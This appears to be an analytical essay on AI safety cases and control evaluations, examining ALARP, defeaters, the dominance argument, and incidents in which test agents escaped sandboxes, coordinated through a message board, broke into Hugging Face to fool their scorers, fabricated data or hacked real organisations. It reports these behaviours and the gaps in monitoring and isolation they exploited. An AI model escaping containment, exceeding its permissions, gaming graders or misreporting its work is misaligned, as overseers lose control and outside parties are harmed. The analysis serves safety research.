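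British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second reviewer would cost the software company $60,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of expected harm. Hiring the reviewer would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company should probably do it anyway, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit.

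Feakins and colleagues think ALARP helps with the problem that, if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. It's hard to see how ALARP solves this, because no finite cost would be disproportionate to removing an infinite harm. A developer would have to give extinction some finite weight before it could use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

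ALARP can help with unforeseen failures, even though nobody can estimate the benefit of preventing a harm they can't describe, because some precautions are justified by the known hazards alone and limit unknown ones as well. Daily backups that the coding agent can't reach would protect against deleted databases, altered test records and probably several things that nobody at the company has imagined. A company without them would have to explain why they weren't reasonably practicable, and it couldn't use the lack of an estimate of the risk from unforeseen failures as an excuse.

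### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

A developer can also search for weaknesses in the safety case itself. Barrett and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a source of doubt about some part of an argument, and distinguish three types. Suppose the software company claims that a hostile agent would succeed in at most 1 percent of its attempts to leak code:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a second red team might have leaked code in 10 of 100 attempts.
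- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps many of the red team's attacks failed only because a test server kept crashing.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The test may have been sound, but the live monitor skips commands in heavy traffic.

An unforeseen outcome undercuts the later step from "these three outcomes are unlikely" to "the system is safe", not the claim about leaks. One of Barrett and colleagues' example arguments includes explicit "completeness claims" wherever it depends on its developers having identified every relevant case. This is good practice because it gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

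They also provide a checklist, written for a safety case that a model cannot assist cyberattacks. It covers faulty logic, cognitive biases, interactions with other systems and "unknown unknowns". For the last item, the developer checks whether it has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. It could truthfully answer yes without learning anything. The item on the availability heuristic, the tendency to rely on whatever comes easily to mind, is more demanding. Its example is a safety case that includes at least one threat nobody is discussing in the literature.

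People who write a safety case want it to succeed, which may distort their reasoning. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest appointing challengers to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. An outside challenger might similarly help with unforeseen outcomes, because they don't share the developer's idea of what could go wrong.

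Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of its argument. One small fragment of a safety case had seven components that all had to hold. If doubts about the components are independent, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each one, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that a developer could often be that confident.

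The claim that the list of outcomes is complete is probably the weakest part of the argument. More testing of the listed outcomes would hardly strengthen it, just as it would hardly resolve doubts about the red team. Statistical estimates of what the list missed might help, within the limits already described.

The usual advice is to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this is difficult when nobody knows what the hazard is. A developer can promise to watch for new hazards after release, but it can't be confident that it would recognise one. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the system's ability to limit damage and recover from it.

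### Whether safety cases are worth writing

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that AI companies should focus on safety cases. Greenblatt argues that asking researchers to explain why a model is safe harms their thinking. The company would probably go ahead even if the argument failed, and there would be pressure to make the argument look as good as possible. Greenblatt would rather companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, mistakes, employees' views and places where there isn't enough evidence to rule out a risk.

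This could help with unforeseen failures. A risk report can describe a strange incident before anyone understands why it matters, whereas a safety case has no obvious place for an incident that doesn't bear on any of its claims.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also collects evidence about risk throughout development. They read Greenblatt's complaint as a version of their own, that badly done safety cases become "paper safety", which only confirms what a company has already decided. This answers part of the objection, but Greenblatt also worries about what a company will do with an unwelcome result, and a better method doesn't change that. Managers who would delay a shutdown for commercial reasons could just as easily ignore an STPA report that identified this risk.

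Others object that risk reports remove the burden of proof that safety cases place on developers, so a lack of evidence may be mistaken for a lack of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear this burden and would let them include a safety case in the report for others to criticise. But Greenblatt expects that requiring safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action.

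Greenblatt gave some rough personal guesses in January 2025, in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. The post considers AI that outperforms top human experts, and a standard of at most a 0.25 percent existential risk over a company's lifetime. If companies built such AI within four years, Greenblatt thought they were less than 20 percent likely to be able to show that they met this standard. Even very favourable evidence might reduce the estimated chance that the model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, only to about 3 percent. Meeting the standard would then require another way to cut the risk about twelvefold. Greenblatt finds control promising, but still thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a control argument could not deliver even a tenfold cut at an affordable cost, partly because it would be hard to be fully confident in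 its assumptions and methods.

Anthropic has since published risk reports, but they still depend on lists of pathways, so changing the format doesn't remove the problem. *STPA Handbook* asks analysts to record the losses they exclude. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first full risk report, similarly proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain why it had left out each risk that other major developers cover. The section would take little effort to write, with a sentence or two being enough for some risks, and it would catch any risk that a competitor had thought of and Anthropic had not.

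## Whether a limit on hostile models also limits accidents

Anthropic's recent reports leave out honest mistakes, among other risks. Control evaluations don't test for them directly, because the red team always plays a hostile model. But a coding agent could wipe a database by accident, do careless work for months or tell managers what they want to hear. Supporters of control can argue that hostility is the worst case, so safeguards that hold against a hostile model will also hold against a careless one. Critics reply that the most important failures don't look like attacks.

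Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases, which deal with accidents, and security cases, which deal with attacks, have historically been different fields, despite efforts to combine them. A control argument puts a security test at the centre of a safety case, so it needs some reason to think that the result also applies to accidents.

### The dominance argument

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of control's main proponents, suggests such a reason in a comment on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Shlegeris writes that control would address some threats that don't involve scheming "as a special case".

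To make this exact, let a policy π be a complete description of what the model does in every situation, including any random choices. Let *B* be the event that at least one scored outcome occurs, and let *E* stand for the conditions of deployment. The dominance argument is then:

If P(*B* | π, *E*) ≤ *p* for every policy π the model could follow, then P(*B* | careless policy, *E*) ≤ *p*.

The limit covers the careless policy because that is one of the policies the model could follow. The proof doesn't depend on the model's motives. The limit also holds if nobody knows whether the model is hostile, careless or neither, since an average of numbers that are all at most *p* is itself at most *p*.

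In practice, a control evaluation measures only the red team's best attack. The resulting limit holds for a hostile model only if that attack is as good as any the model could devise. For accidents, the attack only has to cause the scored outcomes at least as often as carelessness would, so a red team that couldn't match a superhuman schemer might still easily set a limit that holds.

Four things have to stay the same between the test and the accident:

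- **Outcome.** The accident has to end in something the evaluators scored.
- **Permissions.** The careless agent can't have more access than the hostile stand-in had. After months of good work, an engineer might give the agent an administrator's password.
- **Setting.** The tools, the people and the amount of work have to match. A limit for one task isn't a limit for a year.
- **Monitoring.** This includes what staff do after an alert.

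Staff are likely to respond differently to accidents. In the earlier example, the hostile agent had only a 1.6 percent chance of success because the company withdrew it after the first attempt it caught. Suppose a careless agent does the same damage in only 0.1 percent of its attempts and the safeguards again catch 60 percent, but staff treat each one they catch as a bug and withdraw the agent only once in every 100 times. If they don't fix the cause, the chance that it does the damage before they withdraw it is

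0.001 / (0.001 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 14.3%.

A hostile model could exploit the same leniency by making its attacks look like bugs, so the 1.6 percent was never a true limit on hostile models in that company either.

### Deleting data by mistake

Suppose the software company keeps its backups on a server that the coding agent can't write to, and the red team never manages to destroy them. An agent deleting files to free disk space won't destroy them either. The dominance argument works best with a safeguard like this, which blocks the action whatever the agent's reason.

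Monitors are less dependable because they may rely on signs of bad intent. A hostile agent might reveal its intent in its written reasoning, while the careless one truthfully writes that it is freeing disk space. A good red team would disguise its deletions as housekeeping. If it doesn't, the measured rate could be too low for both attacks and accidents. The company could check this with little effort by having the red team replay real accidents from the incident log, command by command.

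Even a valid limit may be too loose to be useful for accidents. Good evidence that a model is unlikely to be hostile tightens the limit on harm from attacks, but it doesn't tighten the limit on harm from accidents, because every model makes mistakes. The company would have to measure its accident rate separately, which it can at least do from ordinary use.

An agent's rate of mistakes can fall while the total damage from them rises. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the model reportedly takes fewer overeager or mistaken actions than its predecessors, but will probably get more important work and less supervision. If an agent makes half as many mistakes and each does three times as much damage on average, the expected damage rises by half.

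### Small errors that add up

Suppose the coding agent makes 50 small errors a day, and each costs $200 to fix. Over 250 working days, that comes to $2.5 million. The evaluators would have counted none of these errors, because none leaked code, planted a hidden flaw or destroyed a backup.

The company could score "errors cost more than $1 million in a year" as an outcome, and the dominance argument would then apply. But each trial would have to represent a year's work. Tests of single tasks wouldn't give the same result. If the limit is 1 percent per task, no limit below 100 percent is guaranteed for 100 tasks, because the limits for each task have to be added together.

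There may also be no good limit on hostile models to start from. Frequent deliberate underperformance on safety research does its damage in a similar way, and Anthropic rated its safeguards against it as weak. Shlegeris acknowledged in 2025 that control researchers had mostly studied how to stop scheming models from causing "concentrated catastrophes", because this was technically simpler.

### Safety research that looks right

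Wentworth thinks that wrong research accepted in good faith is a much bigger danger than scheming by early AI. In Wentworth's simplified model, AI is at first about as capable as people and can speed up research. It later becomes superintelligent, and will then probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. Wentworth argues that control research deals only with deliberate subversion in the first stage. Wentworth considers estimates of 2 to 20 percent sensible for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes later.

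In the disaster Wentworth considers typical, a company asks its early AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The researchers can't safely test the work by building a superintelligence, so they accept it, and the company goes ahead and builds one. In one variant, the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, somebody examines the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming, but its research is still flawed.

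The dominance argument could cover this in principle if evaluators scored how often reviewers accept wrong safety results. A hostile model would submit the most convincing wrong result it could find, so reviewers who rejected 99 percent of those should reject at least that share of honest errors. But evaluators can count wrong acceptances only when they know the right answer, and a company most needs help with questions nobody has answered.

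Models may also be better than the red team at producing convincing errors, even without any intent to deceive. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth argues that people who grade hard-to-check work have predictable biases, and that training rewards output that appeals to those biases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) similarly reports from experience that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. Having another copy of the AI review the work helps, but only up to a point.

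An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 percent of a model's research results are right, and reviewers accept 80 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Then a third of the accepted results are wrong. If the wrong results become more convincing and reviewers accept half of them, 71 percent of the accepted results are wrong.

Wentworth also worries that something good may fail to happen, but a control evaluation counts only bad events. Even if the safeguards stopped every act of sabotage and the reviewers rejected every wrong result, the company could still have no solution.

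### The replies to Wentworth

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20 percent of safety research effort. To Shlegeris, stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale seemed "quite robustly good". Shlegeris had not justified a numerical estimate of its importance, partly because this would require complicated forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

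Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a model as a control problem only if the model is scheming. He and Wentworth therefore roughly agree that control doesn't cover poor work from a model that isn't scheming, but they disagree about how much of the danger comes from such work. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified this disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

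Another commenter put made-up numbers into Wentworth's model. The first stage carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and the second 99 percent, so humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 percent. A billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, which raises the chance of survival to 0.95 percent. The same money spent on alignment, meaning work to give models the right aims, cuts the second risk to 98 percent, which raises the chance of survival to 1.8 percent.

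The commenter concluded that both were worth billions, but on these numbers alignment adds 18 times as much as control, which is close to Wentworth's point about priorities. This result depends on the second stage being much riskier than the first. If the two risks were equal, and money reduced them equally, neither would deserve priority. Another commenter granted that control might be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop, but thought developers would eventually need both to get careful work out of slightly superhuman AI.

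These replies give good reasons to work on control, but they don't show that a low success rate for attacks limits the amount of slop. It probably doesn't limit slop in research on unsolved problems.

### Harm through bad advice

An agent can also cause damage through the people who trust it. Suppose a manager asks the coding agent whether the company still needs last year's backups. The agent says no without checking, and the manager deletes them from an administrator's account. Keeping the backups on a server the agent can't write to doesn't protect them, because the manager can write to it.

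The agent effectively has the permissions of anyone who follows its advice. To test this, the company would need people who act on the hostile stand-in's advice and trust it as much as real managers trust an agent that has been right for months. People who know they are in a red-team exercise will probably check its advice more carefully.

Models sometimes give unfounded advice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* (2026), a model couldn't retrieve earnings figures for a California county, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user wanted. A monitor that checks only an agent's commands wouldn't detect the fabrication. Flattery can be even harder to catch, because an agent might give a manager three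 true reasons for a bad plan and leave out the one reason against it.

A safeguard between the advice and the damage can restore the limit. If the server keeps all deleted backups for 30 days, the company can recover them in that time whether the agent, a saboteur or a misled manager deleted them.

### What Anthropic counts as misalignment

A limit of this kind doesn't depend on knowing why the model acted as it did. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 does need to know, because it measures harm from misalignment only. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the report defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

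1. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.
2. It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

The computation doesn't have to be observable. Honest mistakes, lack of ability and missing information don't count.

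Under this definition, an agent that wipes the only copy of a database has made a mistake if it believed there was another copy. If it suspected there wasn't and carried on to finish its task, it was misaligned. The company loses the same data in both cases, and may never find out whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned. The first condition allows for tools that may not exist yet for examining a model's internal workings (interpretability tools). Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Someone who saw only the labels might take them for ordinary errors.

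Real cases can fall between accident and hostility. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in several such incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was online. A model that believed the instructions made an honest mistake, while one that saw signs of a real system and explained them away would be closer to misalignment.

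Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that an AI can cause misalignment without being misaligned itself. In Mowshowitz's account, the AI might be careless when it starts a group of subagents or trains a new model. Anthropic could count what the subagents do later as misalignment. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's total includes only computations by Mythos 5 and Model 2. The total therefore appears to exclude harm from a new model that one of them trained badly by mistake.

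Mowshowitz likes the definition but would narrow the first condition to computations that a reasonable person would find unjustified on reflection, because sometimes every available option breaks some rule. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm and neglects the incidental harm an AI does while pursuing something else. One example is the failures at OpenAI that led up to the hack of Hugging Face, where most of the harm seemed incidental.

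This is only partly fair. Anthropic's definition of harm-inducing misalignment includes harm that nobody intended, and its April 2026 risk update had already included risks that arise "as a side-effect of a misaligned action". But the same update excluded honest mistakes, which the February description of the threat had included. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" only if it could contribute to one of its priority risks, so the definitions favour the dangers Anthropic has already chosen to prioritise.

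### Why a developer might leave mistakes out

The misalignment chapter needs a defined subject. If it covered every way a model could be wrong, it would have to include billing errors and bad translations, and evidence about covert capabilities would have little bearing on most of these. Mistakes also call for different evidence, because a developer can count them in ordinary use but can't estimate how often attacks would succeed if the model has never attacked.

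Ordinary errors also tend to be visible and correctable. Anthropic's argument that staff would catch at least one of several attempts works better for mistakes than for sabotage, because mistakes aren't timed to avoid detection. If reviewers have only a one in ten chance of noticing an error each time it occurs, they have about a 96 percent chance of noticing it at least once in thirty occurrences.

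Someone still has to recognise the error, and the damage has to be reversible. Reviewers would probably spot many of the coding agent's $200 errors eventually. But they can't undo the deletion of data that has no other copy, and they may never question a wrong research result or bad advice that sounds confident.

Anthropic's August report leaves mistakes out of its misalignment chapter, and this matters more because no other chapter clearly covers them. The report's other two threats are automated research and chemical and biological weapons. A wrong safety result that everyone accepted in good faith, for example, doesn't clearly belong under any of the three.

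## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped a sealed test environment, worked together without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This wasn't an honest mistake, because many of the agents recognised that it went beyond their task. They were trying to pass their tests, not plotting against OpenAI.

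Anthropic has since described lapses of its own. Nobody designed these cases as experiments, and everyone now reads them in hindsight. They are still a useful check on the four positions because they show which assumptions failed in practice and who noticed.

### What OpenAI had assumed

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all fetch it from one internal service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had set up this service partly to keep agents away from public software sites, but the agents used it to get out of their sandboxes.

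OpenAI had identified uncontrolled internet access as a risk, and its controls were meant to address it. It had also tested the sandbox, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got past it by combining flaws in the shared service that nobody had known about.

The tests also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and they took more risks the longer they worked. A hazard analyst could have asked what a persistent agent does when it can't succeed, without imagining that the agent was hostile.

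### Who noticed what

An agent sent the first known message to other agents on May 12, during training. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet through the shared service. The table shows when people noticed the signs.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
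| June 27 | On-call staff at OpenAI | Traced a security alert to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of the shared service, and took it offline |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Announced that somebody had broken into its systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI's responders, after a security alert | Found agents misusing OpenAI's own systems, and began stopping the tests |
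| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matched stolen credentials and connected the two investigations |

On July 5 the responders treated the problem as a security breach. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But other staff had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI is still reviewing why the early signs didn't lead to a faster response, but it acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The responders' categories worked like a list of scored outcomes.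 They included a compromised server, but apparently not cooperation between agents that were supposed to be unconnected.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, separate activity on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, that attack would count as a success for the attacker, not a capture.

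One version of that formula includes the probability *d* that the developer acts on a warning. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong on four occasions and shut the tests down for good only after the fourth. One incident isn't enough to estimate *d*, but it does show that a safety case shouldn't assume *d* is 1. If *d* were one in four, the 1.6 percent risk in the earlier example would rise to about 6 percent.

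This supports the safety engineers' position. An analyst using STPA would have asked when staff might let a dangerous test continue, and what they would have to know to stop it. Mylius imagined a delay caused by commercial pressure. OpenAI's account gives no evidence of that here, and missing information seems enough to explain what happened on July 5. It's harder to say whether an analyst would have thought of this particular gap in advance, because the right question is easy to write down afterwards.

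### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, and three investigators spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The agents broke in to look for a way to fool the program that scored their tests, a motive few analysts would have listed in advance. Many could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they thought the program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

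The agents were also fairly open about what they were doing. They wrote about it in their reasoning and left their messages on OpenAI's own servers. Some experimented with falsifying their records, but in the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Anthropic claims that its models are bad at hiding what they do, but that limits harm only if somebody is looking. OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning did not run on these tests.

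Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to analyze only July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, but nearly everything the investigators read was from July 7 or later. They did not examine the events in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the facts that matter most to a control argument.

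OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. METR took no payment, but was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents to do much of the reading. These AI readers made mistakes that took some time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. The counts of messages and of agents under investigation are probably close to right, because the investigators could check them against the message board, but their account of why those agents acted as they did is less certain.

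### Anthropic's tests were online

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

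Mowshowitz treats the figure of 141,006 as the number of times Claude had open access to the internet, but Anthropic describes these as runs in which Claude "could have obtained" access. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which period, models and kinds of test the figure covers, or whether these were the only incidents.

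Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500, but the break-ins were not spread evenly across scenarios. Four of the six came from the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Even a very large number of runs could miss a problem like this if none of them used that scenario. If every run had been equally likely to produce a break-in, a company that tried 300 would still have had only about a 1.3 percent chance of seeing one.

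The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Mowshowitz cites this as evidence against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The objection has merit, though it applies mainly to monitoring during tests. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

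In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but by the end of August it was blaming both. Another case also suggests that the open connection wasn't the whole explanation. AISI reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access.

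### Safeguards that were off or weakened

Another gap at Anthropic involved filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing figures from Anthropic's August risk report, says the filters did not run on traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

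The danger here was a human user, so this isn't a test of safeguards against a hostile model, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, but 2 percent of such requests go through a channel where it is off, about 3 percent get through, three times as many as the test suggests. Anthropic already listed biological weapons as a threat, so adding more threats to the list would not have fixed the gap in filtering.

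A third lapse at Anthropic happened during training. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it might teach models to hide what they are thinking. After such training, a monitor that reads the reasoning might report fewer problems even though the model behaves no better.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for various faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

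Anthropic had foreseen the danger of training on reasoning, but it didn't know at first that this was happening in its own training runs. A monitor tested before such an accident may catch fewer attacks afterwards, even though nobody has changed it, so the measured catch rate used in a control argument can go out of date.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies the earlier distinctions to the four main cases. "Setting" here includes training, which stretches the term a little.

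| Case | Method | Outcome | Cause | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Largely unforeseen | Internet access foreseen; attack on another company less clearly so | Unforeseen: agents trying to pass a test | Unforeseen: agents were not isolated |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Ordinary hacking techniques | Harm to real organisations, which the tests were not set up to detect | Unforeseen: partly a false belief that the targets were simulated | Unforeseen: the tests were online |
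| Anthropic's filters | None needed | Foreseen: help with weapons | Foreseen: human misuse | Unforeseen: filters off on one channel |
| Anthropic's training on reasoning | None needed | Foreseen: models might learn to hide their reasoning | An accident by the developer | Unforeseen: misconfigured runs trained on the reasoning |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the message board was an unforeseen method in May, but by July the only people who didn't already know about it were those who had to deal with it.

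All four cases involved an unforeseen setting, and only the Hugging Face attack clearly depended on new methods. This is awkward for supporters of control, because red teams are best at finding new methods. But four cases, three of them from one company, are too few to show that settings usually matter most. The table also includes only cases that came to light. It may miss ingenious methods that left no obvious trace, whereas a developer can discover a wrong setting by checking its own records.

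The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, including escapes from test environments, fabricated results and agents acting against their users' wishes. These incidents are a better basis for sorting than four cases, but they don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many other incidents went unnoticed.

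### Would the eight pathways have covered Hugging Face?

The eight pathways are Anthropic's, and OpenAI never claimed to rely on them. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to July 15, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The incident is therefore a rough, single-item version of the held-out test described earlier.

Anthropic's list of pathways arguably covers the OpenAI incident. One pathway is a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, and OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator accounts on its systems and spent days on a project nobody had assigned. Another is sabotage of safety research, and the agents were trying to rig tests meant to show which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic also counts similar pathways as covered if the same safeguards would deal with them. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have raised the alarm however the pathway was classified.

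The first argument against this is that OpenAI launched these agents itself. They were misusing an authorised run, and there is no sign that they copied their own weights. "Sabotage" doesn't fit very well either, because false passes would have made the models look more dangerous than they were, which would be an unlikely way to undermine safety research.

None of the pathways describes breaking into an outside company. The closest is sabotage of research at other major AI developers. The agents took private code and data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI doesn't report any attempt to damage Hugging Face's research. Mowshowitz calls the villainy that many of the pathways require "cartoonish" compared with what happened.

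Anthropic could reply that its list is about catastrophes, and the damage here wasn't catastrophic. That defence is less convincing given that the list's pathways are supposed to be intermediate steps, and unauthorised access to another company's production systems could plausibly be a step towards something much worse.

The list covers some of what happened inside OpenAI but not the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator who scored only its eight outcomes might have recorded the unauthorised accounts and ignored the attack on another company. Adding a ninth pathway for such attacks would fix that.

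It would not fix the weakness in Claim 7, which depends on the safeguards for listed pathways also working against similar unlisted ones. In this case the safeguard most likely to work, monitoring of reasoning, was off where the trouble began. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap.

### The control evaluation that nobody ran

No published control safety case covered any of these tests, and nobody had measured a red team's success rate against this environment and published it as a limit on the risk. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The incident therefore doesn't refute control evaluations.

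OpenAI has since tried to estimate what its normal safeguards would have done. In early experiments, the software and instructions it uses for customers cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a failure nobody foresaw.

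It is also unclear whether a typical control evaluation would have predicted the attack, because many trials test one agent at a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If 1,200 agents work alone, about one will get there on average. There is a 70 percent chance that at least one finds a way, and if the agents can share what they find, all 1,200 can then follow, which raises the average to about 840. A red team that tested isolated agents could measure the 1 in 1,000 chance accurately and still underestimate the number of deployed agents that reach the internet by a factor of 700.

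The evaluators would have had to know that the agents could communicate, and the assumption that failed was that they could not. A red team might have discovered this itself, but only if the test included many agents, the real shared service and enough time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer, so a red team on a small budget would probably have understated the risk.

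One of the METR and Redwood investigators titled a personal essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies these risks for a living was surprised, it would be harsh to blame OpenAI for not predicting the whole attack, but it would be fairer to criticize how it handled the signs in May and June.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" partly as a correction. Axios also links the rise to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic decided in August that its February rating should have been "low" too, so the rise doesn't mean that the models became more dangerous in between. The incidents seem to have made Anthropic less confident in its own arguments, which is a sensible response to this kind of evidence.

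Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to verify that a test is sealed before every evaluation, to confirm that the tasks can be solved, and to have the model itself try to break out first, under close supervision. That last step is adversarial testing, so Anthropic evidently still thinks the method works when applied to the right environment. It also now asks testers to tell a model that it must not use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none, so that a mistake in the set-up doesn't make what they told the model false.

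OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue, much as a safety case does. The June 27 test, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, would have needed such a justification if the system had classed the alert as severe.

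Much of this depends on models' written reasoning continuing to show what they are doing. Training accidents like Anthropic's could make that less likely.
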